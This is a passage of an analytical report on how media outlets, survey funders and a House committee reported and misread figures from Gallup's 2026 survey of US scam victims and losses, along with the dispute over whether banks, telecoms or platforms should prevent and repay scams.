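The biggest mistake came from the American Bankers Association (ABA), whose foundation helped pay for the survey. *Survey finds most U.S. adults were scammed in 2025* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026) said that 68% of adults had personally been victims that year. That would be about 182 million people, 12 times Gallup's estimate. The figure was probably $68 billion misreported as a percentage. It also contradicts the next figure in the article, which put the share of adults who had ever been scammed at 24%.

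ABA Banking Journal later corrected the figure to 6% and apologised in an editor's note. It also changed "most" to "many" in the headline, which now reads *Survey finds many U.S. adults were scammed in 2025* (2026). The error was still online on 9 July, the day after publication, and the note doesn't include the date of the correction. Both versions describe the ABA Foundation as a member of the Alliance but omit that it funded the survey.

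Feedzai, another funder, sells fraud detection. Its blog post *What's Unifying Americans in Polarizing Times?* (2026) contains several errors. Feedzai wrote that 98% of Americans believe scams pose a "national security threat", but Gallup had asked how much of a threat they pose "to individuals in the U.S." Someone worried about their mother's savings could call scams a major threat without having any view on national security. The 98% also includes 32% who chose the weaker of two answers, which Gallup calls a "minor" threat in its text and "mild" in its chart. Feedzai used its version of the result to argue for national security coordination "at the highest levels".

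Feedzai also wrote that 75% of victims did not report the scam, but 79% told at least one organisation. The 75% is the share of the remaining 21% who didn't think reporting would get the money back, or about 16% of all victims (0.75 × 21%). Feedzai's point that law enforcement never hears about most scams still holds, because 87% of scams went unreported to the FTC or federal law enforcement.

In a smaller error, Feedzai says 55% of victims who reported the scam told a financial institution, but Gallup's 55% is a share of all victims. Among those who reported it to anyone, the share would be about 70%.

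Feedzai also put the average loss of $5,578 next to the 15.1 million victims and the $68 billion total. A reader who multiplies the first two numbers gets $84 billion instead of $68 billion, because they describe different groups of victims. Gallup made this mistake easy, because Malek Ash also gives the $5,578 just before the $68 billion, and the full report lists the mean Gallup used for the total, $4,371, only in its methodology pages.

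Feedzai had not corrected the post by 27 July. In it, Feedzai thanked "a coalition of donors" without saying that it was one of them, and advertised its scam detection product. In a short notice, the FINRA Foundation (2026) disclosed its contribution and made no claims about the results.

ConsumerAffairs' *American consumers are being bombarded with scams* attributes to the survey the view that banks, telecoms companies, technology firms and social media platforms should do more to prevent scams. Gallup never published such a finding. The writer may have confused the survey with the AP-NORC poll, which the article also discusses and which did ask about companies. The claim was still in the article on 24 November.

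Gallup estimated total losses at $68 billion, with a range of $33 billion to $114 billion, but left the range out of its press release. ABA Banking Journal, Feedzai and RT all printed the $68 billion figure without the range, so many readers never learned how uncertain the total is.

### Who should prevent scams and who should pay

Banks, phone companies and online platforms disagree about who should stop scams and who should bear the losses. The survey's figures matter to this dispute, and several of its funders have a direct interest in the outcome.

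Part of the dispute is about consent, because US law protects people when someone takes money from their account without authorisation but may not protect them if they were tricked into making the payment themselves. Some legal rules call the first "fraud" and the second a "scam". Gallup counted both as scams if the scammer had tricked the victim, and it didn't publish separate losses for the two, so the $68 billion can't be used to estimate how much a new rule on refunds for authorised payments would cost.

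Banks argue that other industries must do more. American Banker's *House Republicans call for 'cross-Congress' effort on financial fraud* quotes a speaker at a March 2026 House hearing who said that banks could not win alone and that "Other stakeholders must step up." The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for banks, made a similar point in *CBA Commends U.S. House Financial Services Committee Report on Combatting Financial Fraud*, adding that leading banks spend billions of dollars a year on technology and staff.

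The Associated Press (2026) reported that in May the leaders of Congress's Joint Economic Committee asked AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile what they were doing about scams, and complained that customers bore too much of the burden of detecting them. According to PBS's *As losses from scams surge, Congress asks telecoms to do more*, Congress was also scrutinising dating sites, AI companies and data brokers. AT&T and Match Group, which runs dating apps, helped fund Gallup's survey.

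Banks can cite the survey's finding that many scams started on websites, over the phone or on social media. Platforms and phone companies can answer that Gallup found no dominant starting point, or that the money often moved through payment apps and cards. Refund campaigners can cite the finding that two-thirds of victims recovered nothing.

Gallup's press release describes the Alliance's priority as stopping scams "at the source, before they reach the consumer". That suits banks, because it puts much of the work on the companies that carry scammers' calls, messages and ads. It also leaves open who should repay the victims of scams that get through. But the Alliance and JPMorganChase, another funder, have supported a task force that wanted stricter rules for banks, telecoms and technology companies, according to ConsumerAffairs' *New national anti-scam plan urges tougher guardrails on banks,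 telecoms, and tech*.

### Whom the public holds responsible

In Gallup's only published result on this, 82% of adults said the government was doing too little to prevent scammers from reaching people, rather than too much or the right amount. That includes 37% who said "definitely" and 45% who said "probably". Among Democrats, 87% said too little, as did 76% of Republicans.

Gallup published no equivalent result for banks, phone companies or platforms. There is no evidence that the funders kept such a question out, and Gallup published only excerpts from the questionnaire. Someone who read only this survey could still conclude that the public mainly blames the government.

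The AP-NORC poll gives a different impression. AP-NORC asked how much responsibility several groups had for blocking online scams, and the table shows the share of respondents who answered "a great deal" or "quite a lot".

| Group | All adults | Under 30 | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks or credit card companies | 65% | 55% | 77% |
| Social media companies | 58% | 52% | 67% |
| Individuals themselves | 57% | Not given | Not given |
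| Federal government | 54% | 50% | 67% |

Banks come first, and the other three are too close to rank with confidence. Older people expect more from banks, social media companies and the government than younger people do. The two polls are consistent, because someone can hold banks mainly responsible and still think the government does too little.

### The figures in Congress

The clearest use of the survey in policymaking is in *Fighting Back*, a report that Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee published on 22 July 2026. They cited Gallup's figure of 15 million victims on the first page but did not use its estimate of $68 billion in losses. Instead, they wrote that unreported cases would raise the $15.9 billion in losses reported for 2025 to an estimated $196 billion. But $196 billion is the FTC's higher estimate for 2024, which it calculated from a smaller reported total.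 Divided among Gallup's 15.1 million victims, $196 billion would be about $13,000 each, three times the mean loss Gallup found.

Caution about surveys probably doesn't explain the choice. Elsewhere in the report, the committee cites a survey in which 200 business leaders reported losing $114 billion to fraud and scams, then suggests that the total for all US companies would probably reach "into the trillions".

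The committee also misread the AI result. It wrote that in a survey of over 5,000 adults, "12 percent reported being scammed with the use of AI". Twelve percent of adults would be about 32 million people, twice the committee's own figure for victims of all scams. The 12% applies only to respondents who described a scam, so the correct share of adults is about 1.2%. The committee added that 12% was probably too low because AI is hard to identify, but it didn't consider that respondents might also report AI by mistake.

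Some of Gallup's other findings conflict with the committee's claims. The committee wrote that Americans at all income levels are equally likely to become victims and that education no longer protects them. Gallup found higher rates among people with lower incomes and those without a bachelor's degree. To support its claim about education, the committee noted that people with a degree submitted about 37% of fraud reports, roughly their share of the population. But if graduates are more likely to report a scam, they could account for that share of reports and still fall victim less often.

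The committee asks more of platforms and phone companies than of banks. It wants platforms to verify advertisers and asks Congress to consider the SCAM Act, which would penalise technology companies for fraudulent ads. It also suggests that regulators consider requiring phone companies and others to monitor for and remove scam messages. For banks, it mainly proposes removing legal obstacles, for example by letting them hold suspicious payments for longer. ABA Banking Journal's *House Republicans propose whole-of-ecosystem approach to combat fraud, scams* (2026) highlighted the point that scams begin long before a customer contacts the bank.

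Most of these proposals would make sense whether Americans lost $68 billion or $196 billion. The total would matter much more for a rule requiring companies to refund victims, because it would help determine the rule's cost. Gallup's findings on reporting are more relevant to another of the committee's recommendations, a unified complaint system. At least a dozen federal agencies and portals now accept complaints, and most adults told Gallup they wouldn't know where to report a $5,000 loss.

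Other publications used different totals. In August, AARP's *Lawmakers* (2026), a form letter for supporters to send to Congress, put the previous year's losses at nearly $200 billion. Schneid's *Americans Lost Nearly $18 Billion Last Year to Cyberscams* (2026), which covered a congressional investigation into federal help for victims, used a headline figure close to the FBI's $17.7 billion in reported losses from cyber-enabled fraud.

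No official estimate settles the question. Orrick's *GAO reports continuing lack of agency coordination to combat fraud* (2026), a law firm's summary of testimony to Congress, describes at least 13 federal agencies working on scams without an overall strategy. Lawmakers kept pressing for better coordination in the autumn. After Democrats on the Joint Economic Committee released a report, Senator Maggie Hassan discussed her investigation of companies and federal agencies in Marketplace's *Could federal agencies and private firms do more to prevent scams?* (2026). Schoeff's *Britt bill would launch national office to combat financial fraud* (2026) covers the Senate proposal.

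Gallup may publish more from the same survey, since the project announcement that Somos reposted called the spring results "initial". On the day of publication, Gallup's project page featured only *United States of Scams*.
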